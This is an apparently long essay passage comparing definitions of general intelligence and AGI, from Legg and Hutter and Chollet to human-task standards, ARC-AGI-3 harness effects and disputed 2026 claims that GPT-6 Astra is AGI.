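This theorem has come up in a dispute about whether general intelligence exists at all. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* describes an exchange in late 2025 between LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. LeCun said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, although human intelligence is highly specialized and only seems general to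 us. He gave the example of chess, which people play badly because they have too little memory to explore many lines of play.

Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any practical, finite system has to specialize to some degree in the kind of problem it is learning, but argued that a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He said that human brains and AI foundation models approximate Turing machines, which are idealized computers that can carry out any computation. He also found it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess, science and the 747.

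His evidence about chess and aircraft is better than his appeal to Turing machines. With enough memory, a cheap programmable calculator is an approximate Turing machine too. It could run any program, but nobody would call it generally intelligent, because somebody else has to find the right program. The thermostat that could tick out a bridge design in Morse code had a similar limitation. A brain's generality depends on how much it can learn with the time, memory and data it has.

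Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) make this objection in their position paper *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, its finite memory, time and attention allow it to handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

They are right that people can learn only a sliver of all possible rules. A rule that gives a yes-or-no answer for every combination of 60 yes-or-no inputs has 2^60 answers, and a list of them would fill about 144 petabytes, or 144 million gigabytes. Almost no such rule has a description much shorter than its list, so no brain could learn a typical one. This is hardly a serious handicap, because a rule with no shorter description has no pattern to discover, and even an ideal learner would have to see nearly every answer. Chess is better evidence for LeCun's view, because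 it has plenty of structure and people still play it much worse than computers do.

### Whether the theorem applies to our world

Goldfeder and colleagues use the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that definitions claiming true generality are infeasible. They say this applies to Legg and Hutter's definition because no system with finite resources could perform well in every computable environment.

Legg and Hutter had already answered a critic who used the theorem this way. The theorem applies to an average that weights all environments equally, and theirs weights them unequally. Their formula also scores agents on a scale without a pass mark, so it can rank two agents even if both fail in most environments. The scale can still be useful even if Goldfeder and colleagues are right to leave a perfect score out of their list of feasible goals.

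Equal weights also describe our world poorly. Under equal weights, someone who had burned a hand on a hot stove a hundred times would have no reason to expect the next touch to hurt. Hibbard concluded from his own proof that a useful measure must weight environments so that agents can predict the future from the past. He proposed environments that programmers could write in an ordinary programming language, with upper and lower limits on program length. Actions and observations would be numbers, so that similar actions would usually have similar results, as they do in the physical world.

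The theorem still supports the weaker conclusion that a learner can beat chance only by treating some patterns as more likely than others, and so will do badly in a world where those patterns are rare. Anyone who calls a system general should therefore specify the range of environments in which it does well. That range need not be narrow, because the environments that obey our laws of physics include every problem anyone has ever had to solve, even though they are a tiny fraction of the mathematically possible ones.

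Goldfeder and colleagues have another argument, which doesn't need the theorem. If a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each task's share approaches zero, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks should do better at them. This assumes that each task needs its own share, but someone who learns to read can use the skill in law, medicine and cookery. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share an underlying structure and can do harm when they compete for the model's capacity. How much learning one task helps with another is therefore a factual question, as it was for Yudkowsky's bee and beaver.

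Their best example of specialization is AlphaFold, which made dramatic progress in predicting protein shapes because its designers concentrated on that one problem. They doubt that an AI for folding both proteins and laundry would match a specialist at either. They may well be right, but a system can be general without being the best at everything. The generalist in the three environments did worse than the specialist at the specialist's own task but still had the higher score. A general system could also run AlphaFold when it needed a protein's shape, as a human biologist does.

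Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with *superhuman adaptable intelligence*. A system with this intelligence could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. Their proposal probably doesn't give up generality, since "any task humans can do" is at least as broad as many definitions of AGI. Beyond those tasks, the breadth depends on which tasks count as useful, and they leave that for others to define.

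### Efficiency at learning

Goldfeder and colleagues consider their definition most similar to one François Chollet published in 2019. Chollet defined a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over some range of tasks. His definition takes into account what the system knew in advance, how much experience it has had, and how far it must generalize beyond that experience. Suppose two programs learn to play an unfamiliar board game equally well, one after 50 games and the other after 5 million. By this definition, the program that needed 50 games is much more intelligent, unless its designers built the winning strategy into it.

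Chollet would disagree with Legg and Hutter about a machine that looks up the correct response to each situation in an enormous table. The philosopher Ned Block used a machine like this to argue that a system could behave intelligently without being intelligent. Legg and Hutter reply that they don't care how a system works as long as it succeeds in a wide range of environments, so a big enough table would have high universal intelligence. On Chollet's definition, the machine would have almost no intelligence, because it never acquires a skill.

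Learning quickly does raise an agent's score under the formula somewhat, because a slow learner loses rewards before it finds the best action. But a big enough table could match a fast learner until something happened that wasn't in the table.

ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet co-founded, tests AI systems on puzzles that are meant to be new to them. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which ARC Prize published in September 2026, counts a system as AGI if it can learn every skill that people can, at least as efficiently as they do. This definition combines Chollet's emphasis on learning with a human standard. ARC-AGI-3, the foundation's third series of puzzles, consists of turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore each game, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it.

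ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public and reports that humans can solve all of them. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. Counting actions can distinguish a player who has understood the rules from one who tries every move in turn.

Scores rose quickly in 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the *harness*, the software that presents the game to the model and controls what it can remember between moves.

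With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using them. OpenAI had already found that these two features mattered. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with both features on.

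| GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The harness made more difference than the amount of reasoning. With the Standard harness, Astra even did worse with low reasoning effort than with none. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the Standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that same harness, which is still a very large improvement.

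In Legg and Hutter's terms, the harness is part of the agent. Their agent chooses each action using the whole history, and a model that has lost its earlier reasoning has less information to use. The two figures are therefore for two different agents that contain the same model. Which figure is better depends on the question. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies and expects a future AGI to succeed with it. The Provider Adapter is perhaps closer to the conditions for the human players, who could remember their earlier reasoning.

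With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage in this kind of efficiency. But "speed of learning" can also be measured in hours or money, and a system that is efficient by one measure may be wasteful by another. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, while the human players cost roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

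Counting actions within the game also leaves out what Astra learned before it started playing. Chollet's definition requires some allowance for this, but nobody has a good way to measure how much a model's training helped with a particular game. ARC Prize tries to limit that help by designing unfamiliar games that need only basic knowledge, but this doesn't measure how much help remains.

Some people claimed that Astra was AGI, but ARC Prize declined to call it that. It had said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same position always has the same result, so they don't represent the complexity of the real world. ARC Prize was right to be cautious. A near-perfect score is strong evidence that a system can learn new games of this kind from very little experience, but much weaker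 evidence that it can learn to run a hospital, where the goals conflict and some mistakes are permanent. A system could also win every game without affecting anything outside the software that runs them.

### Many goals in one environment

Generality can also mean success at many goals within a single environment. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens and colleagues (2025) define a general agent as a policy that is given a goal and comes close enough to the best possible performance across a large set of simple goals, such as steering the environment into a particular state. They prove that if the set is diverse enough and includes goals that take several steps, the agent must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment, and its policy contains all the information needed to simulate that environment.

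An agent's choices can reveal a model of its environment. Suppose a door sometimes sticks, and an agent will push it 100 times. Before it starts, the agent has to bet on the result by pressing a red or a blue button. Red wins if the door opens more than *r* times, and blue wins if it opens *r* times or fewer. A capable agent will choose red when *r* is low and blue when *r* is high. If it switches at *r* = 70, it is acting as if the door opens about 70% of the time, even if it has never stated a probability. Somebody who repeated this test for every action in every situation could build a table that predicts what the environment will do.

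The theorem establishes that the agent contains the information, but the agent need not consult it as a person consults a map. The theorem applies to any agent that meets its conditions, including one that learned through trial and error and was never built to make predictions. This result fits LeCun's view that intelligence consists of predicting the consequences of actions and using the predictions to plan. But it does not support the idea that designers must deliberately build in a world model, because a sufficiently general agent would have one anyway.

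Richens and colleagues assume that the agent can observe the full state of its environment and that what happens next depends only on the present state and the agent's action. These are strong assumptions. A poker player, for example, cannot see all the cards. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the environment and to agents that act partly at random. It also shows that less general agents contain enough information for a world model, because its improved proof requires only goals that combine two different subgoals.

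Richens and colleagues point out that the theorem also limits agents, because an agent without an accurate model of an environment can't be close to the best at all these goals. An agent inside the physical universe has no room for a complete model of it, which suggests that the agent could not be general over every goal that physics allows. But the agent may not need a complete model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) explains that a model has to capture only the properties that matter for its purpose. For example, an engineer can build a safe bridge without knowing the position of every atom in the steel. So the theorem counts against an agent that could attain every possible outcome, but not against one that could attain a very wide range of the outcomes people care about.

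### Agents inside their environments

All these approaches treat the agent as separate from its environment. Nothing in Legg and Hutter's model can damage the agent, erase its memory or cut off its power, and the agent can compute for any length of time between actions. Orseau and Ring point out that a real agent built to maximize Legg and Hutter's score would compute forever and never act. They also warn that an agent may take serious risks if it doesn't recognize that something could alter its memory.

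In the first stage of their embedded version, the agent proposes the program it will run next, but the environment determines which program it gets. In the second stage, the agent also has no more computing power than its world provides. The best agent is then the program within a length limit that leads to the most valuable future once somebody puts it into the world.

They illustrate this with a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. One patch of cells is the agent, and a pattern within the patch is its "heart". The agent scores a point for each step that its heart survives, and patterns that drift in from elsewhere on the grid can destroy the heart. A successful agent might have to learn to detect and avoid these patterns. After the first step, no clear boundary separates the agent from the rest of the grid. The designers could also score the agent by the number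 of cells that are on across the whole grid.

Orseau and Ring would accept a single accurate model of the real world in place of many possible ones. The score would then depend on what the agent's program leads to in the real world, so it would measure something closer to causal reach than to breadth. A program that could do only one thing might get the highest score if that were all its designers valued.

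Embedding also means that no agent can do at least as well as every other agent in every environment. For any agent, there is a possible environment that detects its code and always gives it no reward, while giving every other agent the full reward. Less extreme examples are common. A website may block one company's AI and admit another's, even if the two would behave identically.

Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, objects to scoring software on its own. He represents the result of running a program as *f*₃(*f*₂(*f*₁)), where *f*₁ is the software, *f*₂ is whatever interprets it and *f*₃ is the rest of reality. If one computer swaps the commands for "left" and "right", a program that wins a game on an ordinary computer may lose on that one. A claim about how well *f*₁ performs therefore means little unless it also specifies *f*₂. Bennett's main example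 is AIXI, which is guaranteed to be the most intelligent agent only if it uses the same reference machine as the person who scores it. He quotes later work by Jan Leike and Hutter himself, who concluded that this dependence "undermines all existing optimality properties for AIXI".

Bennett instead defines tasks by what a particular body or piece of hardware can distinguish and do. He also argues that, among the rules that fit the examples, a learner should choose the "weakest" rather than the simplest, meaning the one that excludes the fewest possibilities. He reports that in experiments weak rules generalized at 1.1 to 5 times the rate of simple ones. His proof that this is the best strategy assumes that all tasks are equally likely, on the grounds that unequal odds would in effect favor some goals over others. But people and animals meet some tasks far more often than others, so treating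 all tasks as equally likely is as much a choice of weights as Legg and Hutter's preference for short programs.

His objection to scoring software by itself is stronger than his alternative. GPT-6 Astra's best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when ARC Prize changed the software around the model but not the model itself.

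## Generality as the range of human tasks

A definition that covers every possible environment must weight them, and the choice of weights can reverse how systems rank. Most companies and forecasters avoid this problem by starting from what people can do. Human work and abilities form a long and varied list, and every item matters to somebody. These definitions still differ over which people set the standard, how many tasks a system must manage, how well it must do them, and whether it needs a body.

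### The wordings

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Autonomous" excludes a system that works well only while a person directs each step, and "outperform" means that matching human performance is not enough. Because "systems" is plural, the definition leaves open whether one system must do all of this work or several specialized systems would count.

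"Economically valuable work" is a broad category only if the economy is varied. In a country where most paid work was farm labour, as was common in 1800, machines that could plough, sow and harvest by themselves would have met the definition even if they could not write a letter. The work that counts as economically valuable also changes over time. Firms once employed clerks to do arithmetic, but few would pay them to do it now that computers can. "Most" is also ambiguous, because a system might outperform people in a majority of jobs that together account for only a minority of wages.

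In *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper that sorts AI systems into levels, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) object to defining AGI by economic value. They argue that some abilities we associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity and emotional skill, have no well-defined price. They also think such a definition implies that somebody must put a system to work before it counts as AGI, which law or custom might prevent for reasons unrelated to what the system can do.

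"Levels of AGI" separates *performance*, how well a system does a task compared with people, from *generality*, the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance.

| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
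| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold | None |

A "Competent AGI" reaches the second level on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues think this level best matches most earlier ideas of AGI, but they place the threshold in OpenAI's Charter nearer to "Exceptional". If they are right, a system could be an AGI by most people's definitions and still be two levels short of OpenAI's. Morris and colleagues divide breadth into two classes, narrow and general, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use six grades.

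They leave open which tasks belong on the list and how many a system must pass. They expect the share to be very high but below 100%, since each person is also better at some tasks than others. But they also write that you can show a system is not an AGI at a given level just by identifying tasks that people can typically do and it can't. These statements conflict if the system fails only a few tasks.

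Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, start from abilities instead of tasks. They define an AGI as a system whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of a "well-educated adult". They base their test on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities that psychologists built from over a century of test results. A system can earn up to 10 points for each of ten abilities, and a total of 100 means AGI.

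| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Both models are now old, but their scores still illustrate how the method works and why Hendrycks and colleagues warn against relying on the total and recommend publishing all ten scores. A system could score 90 and be unable to form any lasting memory, which would make it useless for a job that takes weeks to learn.

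The total also depends on how the abilities are weighted. A list of human abilities is much shorter than a list of possible environments, but someone still has to choose the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues weight the abilities equally and acknowledge that other weightings could be reasonable. If knowledge, reading and mathematics counted for 20 points each and the other seven abilities shared the remaining 40, GPT-5 would score 74 instead of 57.

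Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning, problem solving, and social cognition. The paper proposes giving the same tasks to an AI system and to a large sample of people, under the same conditions and with the same tools. The resulting profile shows the percentage of people the system outperforms in each faculty. The paper doesn't declare any profile to be AGI, and it calls for further scrutiny even of a system in the 99th percentile on all ten.

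Unlike these definitions, Dario Amodei's definition of "powerful AI" includes the system's interfaces as well as its Nobel-level intelligence. The system has the interfaces "available to a human working virtually", including text, audio, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet. The same model could therefore qualify with an internet connection and fail to qualify without one, even though it would get the same score on any test of mental abilities that didn't need the connection.

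### Which people, and how many tasks

OpenAI has also defined AGI more loosely, in *Our vision for the future of AGI*, as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree*, "Which humans? Smarter at what?"

Majumdar (2026) makes the same objection more formally in *The Relativity of AGI*. People differ in education, culture and the tools they can use, and they haven't agreed on a list of tasks or a way to combine the results. He concludes that "human-level intelligence" is a sociological comparison and can't serve as a theoretical definition.

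A system's rank can depend heavily on which people it is compared with. Suppose that 20 adults in a sample of 1,000 play chess seriously, and that a program beats six of the 20 and all of the other 980. It is at the 30th percentile of serious players but outperforms 98.6% of the whole sample. Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so the program would fall short of "Competent" at chess. Burnell and colleagues want a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, most of whom would be poor at most specialized skills. By "well-educated adult", Hendrycks and colleagues mean somebody highly proficient in everything they test, which is a more demanding standard than a college degree.

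A standard that combines several abilities can also be harder to meet than it sounds. If ten abilities were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median in all of them (0.5^10). Human abilities tend to go together, so the true proportion is higher, but probably still small. An AI with a typical person's mix of strengths and weaknesses would therefore fall below the median in at least one ability.

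Whether a system counts as general also depends on how many failures the standard allows. Majumdar summarizes performance over a set of tasks either by the average score or by the highest score that the system reaches on all but a fraction *δ* of the tasks.

Suppose a system scores 0.95 on nine equally common tasks and 0 on the tenth. Its average is 0.855. If the standard allows failure on 10% of tasks (*δ* = 0.1), the system's result is 0.95, but if it allows failure on only 5%, the result is 0. Current AI systems often have uneven profiles like this, which researchers call "jagged". Two people could agree about every score and still disagree about whether such a system is general, because one wants competence at most tasks and the other wants it at nearly all.

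Majumdar also proves that tiny changes in the mixture of tasks can disqualify a system as an AGI. In the example with *δ* = 0.1, the result drops from 0.95 to 0 if the task the system fails becomes slightly more common, say 11% of the total instead of 10%.

This is a good reason to publish the list of tasks, but it doesn't make the idea of human-level performance useless. A standard can be unclear in borderline cases and still be clear in most cases. A pocket calculator is not an AGI by any of these definitions, and a system that did every human task better than the best human would satisfy nearly all of them.

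A system far from the threshold is also much less fragile than Majumdar's result might suggest. If the standard allowed failure on up to half the tasks, at least 40% of the weight would have to move to the task the system fails before the verdict changed. The exception is when failures lie very close to successes, for example when a system answers a question correctly but fails a reworded version. A slight change in how people phrase their questions could then turn many successes into failures.

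Morris and colleagues suggest a practical version of this reply, in which testers keep adding new tasks until any remaining failures are too specialized or unusual to matter. That is reasonable for a system that passes almost everything, but it gives little help with one that passes most of the list and fails at something a child can do.

Goldfeder and colleagues object that the human standard is too narrow. They argue that a definition based only on humans can't be called general, since human abilities cover a small part of what is possible, and they suspect that people equate human intelligence with general intelligence partly out of self-flattery. This is mainly an objection to the word "general". Someone who wants to know whether a machine can do people's jobs still has a good reason to use a list of human tasks, whatever the machine is called. *Definitional alignment before capability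 alignment* (2026), which proposes criteria for judging claims about AGI, accepts both human and non-human standards, as long as the definition states its standard precisely and a system could fail to meet it.

### Whether physical tasks count

Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, suggested a test in which a machine enters an unfamiliar house and makes a cup of coffee. It would have to find the kitchen, recognize the coffee maker, look for a mug and open a drawer that sticks.

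Suppose the machine has no body, but a guest points a phone camera at the kitchen and follows its instructions. The machine still has to understand the kitchen and plan the steps. It doesn't have to grip a mug, but it needs the guest to cooperate. If there is no camera either, and the machine only writes instructions in advance, it needs to know how people usually make coffee but can't react to the drawer. The coffee might be equally good in all three cases, but only the version with a robot requires the machine to control a body.

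Morris and colleagues think that physical skill makes a system more general but shouldn't be a condition of AGI. They note that most definitions concentrate on non-physical tasks and that robots lag behind. The lag is a weak reason to exclude physical skill from a definition, because nobody would exclude reading just because machines were bad at it. A better reason is that people who are completely paralysed don't lose their general intelligence. Even so, the two-class division doesn't capture the extra generality that Morris and colleagues acknowledge. An AI that could do every office job would be classed as "general" whether or not it could also cook.

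Hendrycks and colleagues exclude motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than "the quality of its actuators or sensors". But they don't apply this rule consistently. A system can earn 3 of the 100 points for the quality and responsiveness of its voice, 1 for moving a mouse pointer quickly, and 10 for vision. A blind mathematician would lose at least the 10 points for vision, though few people would doubt that she has general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues do count physical tasks when they define a separate category, "Replacement AI", as AI that performs almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people and so makes human labour economically obsolete.

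Google DeepMind's 2026 taxonomy is less clear about the body. Burnell and colleagues list motor control, "the ability to control a body or robotic actuators", as part of generating outputs. Morris and Shane Legg worked on both Google DeepMind papers, so including motor control looks like a change from their 2023 position. However, the simplest scoring method Burnell and colleagues suggest combines all the results within a faculty, so very good writing and speech could perhaps offset weak motor control. They also quote Mark Gubrud's 1997 definition without its words "industrial or military". Those words mattered to Gubrud, who was warning about the military dangers of machines that could run a factory or plan a battle.

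Forecasters need criteria for general AI that people can check. The forecasting site Metaculus has a question about the "first general AI system" that includes a robotic task, in which the system assembles a detailed model car from written instructions using whatever actuators it is given. This tests whether the system can control a machine but not whether it could obtain one. The Forecasting Research Institute instead asks its panels about AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. This requires somebody to decide which occupations count. Accountants and bricklayers are easy to classify, but doctors are harder because their work includes reading scans, talking to patients and physically examining them.

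The definition in OpenAI's Charter, which is about paid work in general, doesn't mention bodies. Morris and colleagues suspect that OpenAI never meant to include physical work, because the company closed its robotics division in 2021. But bricklaying is economically valuable, and the definition makes no exception for it. If physical tasks made up 40% of the value of all paid work, a system that could do none of them would have to outperform people at more than 83% of the remaining work (0.5 ÷ 0.6) to exceed half of the total. If physical tasks made up more than half, no system could qualify without controlling machines, however intelligent it was.

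A system that can't do physical tasks itself can still have physical effects through networked machines and willing people, as the "powerful AI" Amodei describes would. For example, if all the cranes on a building site could be operated remotely, office work at a keyboard could include lifting steel.

Anyone who removes the physical requirement therefore assumes either that people or other machines will be available to do the physical work, or that their availability is irrelevant to the concept. The first assumption is a prediction about the world that could be true in a modern laboratory and false in a flooded village. The second suits a definition of intelligence.

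### GPT-6 Astra

Soon after OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang wrote that "AGI has arrived". Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, a chipmaker and major partner of OpenAI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called the launch the beginning of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) examined these statements and pointed out that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold, which makes the claims very hard to check. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that a system cannot pass a definition it has no way of failing.

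Earlier in the year, according to R&D World, Brockman had said that OpenAI was "70 to 80% there", and that an AGI would still be jagged but would be able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. This definition would be reasonable if somebody listed the tasks. Huang had already said that year that AGI existed, but he meant an AI agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. An agent could create one such app through luck or narrow skill, so this is a weak test of generality.

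The AGI Society then collected the available evidence. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a system can operate a computer. Astra scored lower on several other benchmarks, including 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Without results from people who took the same tests with the same tools, these scores don't show Astra's human percentile, and even a low score doesn't prove that Astra is worse than people, who might score lower. ARC-AGI-3 has a human baseline, but it measures how well a player learns unfamiliar games.

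OpenAI also announced a proposed proof concerning the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous unsolved question about the equations for fluid flow. The AGI Society notes that a more capable internal model produced the proof, which still needs independent scrutiny, while Astra only formalized and checked it. Counting the proof as evidence that Astra is an AGI therefore credits Astra with another system's work. The distinction matters less under the Charter, because the plural "systems" might cover both models.

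Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of such claims, disagreed with Huang. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites his earlier description of AGI as intelligence that is "flexible and general", with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to or beyond those of people. Reliability matters because even a small error rate can make a mistake likely over a long task. If a system has a 99.99% chance of writing each line of a program correctly, independently of the others, it has only about a 37% chance of writing 10,000 lines without a mistake.

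In 2022 Marcus proposed five tests: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an arbitrary kitchen, writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines, and translating mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbolic form. He later agreed on ten tasks with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had worked at OpenAI. The longer list keeps every original test except cooking, so none of its tasks requires a body. It adds writing short biographies without invented facts, writing legal briefs without invented cases, and learning a new video game within hours. The last three tasks are writing Pulitzer-worthy books, writing Oscar-worthy screenplays, and making Nobel-worthy discoveries.

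According to the AGI Society, Marcus and Brundage said that completing at least eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI, and Marcus referred to these criteria in his response to Huang. Seven of the tasks don't involve prizes, so a system that completed eight would have to complete at least one that does. Hardly any human could pass this test, so failing it wouldn't prove that a system is less general than a typical person. Passing it would be much more convincing evidence of generality than a high score on one benchmark.

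Astra's results are relevant to at least two of the ten tasks. It learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, and it formalized the Navier–Stokes proof. Neither result is quite enough to complete a task, because the games have fixed rules and no language, and one proof doesn't show that Astra could formalize any proof somebody chose. The tasks about films, books and screenplays need human judges.

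The evidence gives different answers under different definitions:

| Definition or test | Is Astra an AGI, or does it pass? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wide range of topics and tasks, with no performance standard | Yes | Language models already met this in 2023 |
| "Emerging AGI", from Morris and colleagues | Yes | ChatGPT reached this level in 2023 |
| "Competent AGI", from Morris and colleagues | Plausible but untested | No agreed set of tasks exists |
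| Hendrycks and colleagues | Untested | Their published scores are for GPT-4 and GPT-5 |
| Burnell and colleagues | No verdict | They set no AGI threshold, and several faculties lack good tests |
| OpenAI's Charter | Probably no | Nobody has shown that it outperforms people at most paid work |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Probably no | Falling short in a single occupation is enough to fail |
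| Amodei's "powerful AI" | Not shown | It can use a computer, but the standard is Nobel level in most relevant fields |
| Eight of Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | Untested as a whole | Evidence bears on only a few of the tasks |
| Metaculus's robotic task | Untested | It needs a trial with a robot |
| Wozniak's coffee test | No on its own, untested with a robot | Astra has no body |

The two clear "yes" answers rely on standards so easy to meet that Astra doesn't strengthen the case. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the best language models were already AGIs because they could discuss many topics, do many tasks and learn from examples. Morris and colleagues replied that a general system must also perform well, so one that writes code and does mathematics unreliably is not yet general enough. If the term covers every capable chatbot since 2023, AGI had already existed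 for three years when Huang said it "has arrived".

The "probably no" for the Charter rests on missing evidence. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, considers a similar standard, under which an employer would prefer an AI to a person for almost any job. Writing before Astra, when Claude Opus 4.6 was a leading model, he said that AI had clearly not met it. He also rejected the reply that AI is already intelligent enough and needs only the right supporting software, because some of the gaps seemed to be in basic skills and because building that software is a large part of the challenge. Astra may have closed some of the gaps. Brockman emphasized that it can fill in forms and work through spreadsheets, often at superhuman speed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, with an updated harness, the model completes tasks on one web benchmark 1.9 times as fast as users could with GPT-5.6 Sol, though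 speed on web pages is a small part of what employers pay for.

Toby Walsh, the chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that he would "eat [his] hat" if Astra could do every trivial thing that an eight-year-old can. He is very likely right, but his objection applies only to definitions that require every human ability. A system could fail at several things a child can do and still meet a definition that requires "most cognitive tasks". Walsh also doubts there will ever be a single test for AGI, because of the "general" in the name. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called the term "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", though he also said that AGI was "sort of" here.

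The untested answers may depend on what counts as part of Astra. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, which limits a system to 90 out of 100 on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale. Developers often compensate by giving a model a very long text to work from or a way to search stored documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions", which can create a brittle illusion of generality, and they don't regard document search as a substitute for a memory that learns from experience. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, though they admit this is like concluding that picking up a calculator makes a person more intelligent. An Astra that kept good notes and consulted them for months might therefore pass a memory test under one approach and fail it under the other.

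## Defining AGI by its effects on the world

Scores on human tasks don't measure what a system could bring about in the world. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their measurement of mental abilities doesn't directly predict automation or the spread of AI through the economy. Someone who cares mainly about effects could instead define a system as general if, starting with ordinary resources, it can achieve a wide range of physically possible outcomes across unrelated domains.

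As before, to attain an outcome, the system must be able to both find the plan and carry it out. "Unrelated domains" excludes a specialist, however powerful, and "ordinary starting means" excludes a system that succeeds because of unusual equipment or wealth.

To apply the definition, someone has to choose the outcomes, the starting means, the deadline and the required chance of success. Suppose the system has a year and starts with a laptop, an internet connection and £10,000. The list has ten outcomes from ten unrelated domains, including a profitable bakery, a repaired footbridge, a new mathematical theorem and a change to a town's parking rules. The system passes if it has at least an 80% chance of attaining each of eight outcomes, taken one at a time.

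Almost everyone would fail this test, so whoever sets the threshold has to decide whether people should count as general. The result also depends heavily on starting resources. An ordinary person with £10 million could hire a baker, a builder and a mathematician, and might pass.

### Abilities and results

Yudkowsky proposed a closely related definition in 2008, in *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*. He defines optimization as steering the world towards outcomes that the agent prefers, and measures its power by the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good, by the agent's own preferences, as the one it produces. The smaller the share, the greater the power. If the share is one in 1,024, the agent has exerted 10 bits of optimization. Yudkowsky then measures intelligence by dividing this power by the resources the agent used, or by the amount of earlier optimization that went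 into making it. The LessWrong Wiki, which compares this idea with Legg and Hutter's, describes intelligence in Yudkowsky's sense as a capacity for efficient cross-domain optimization.

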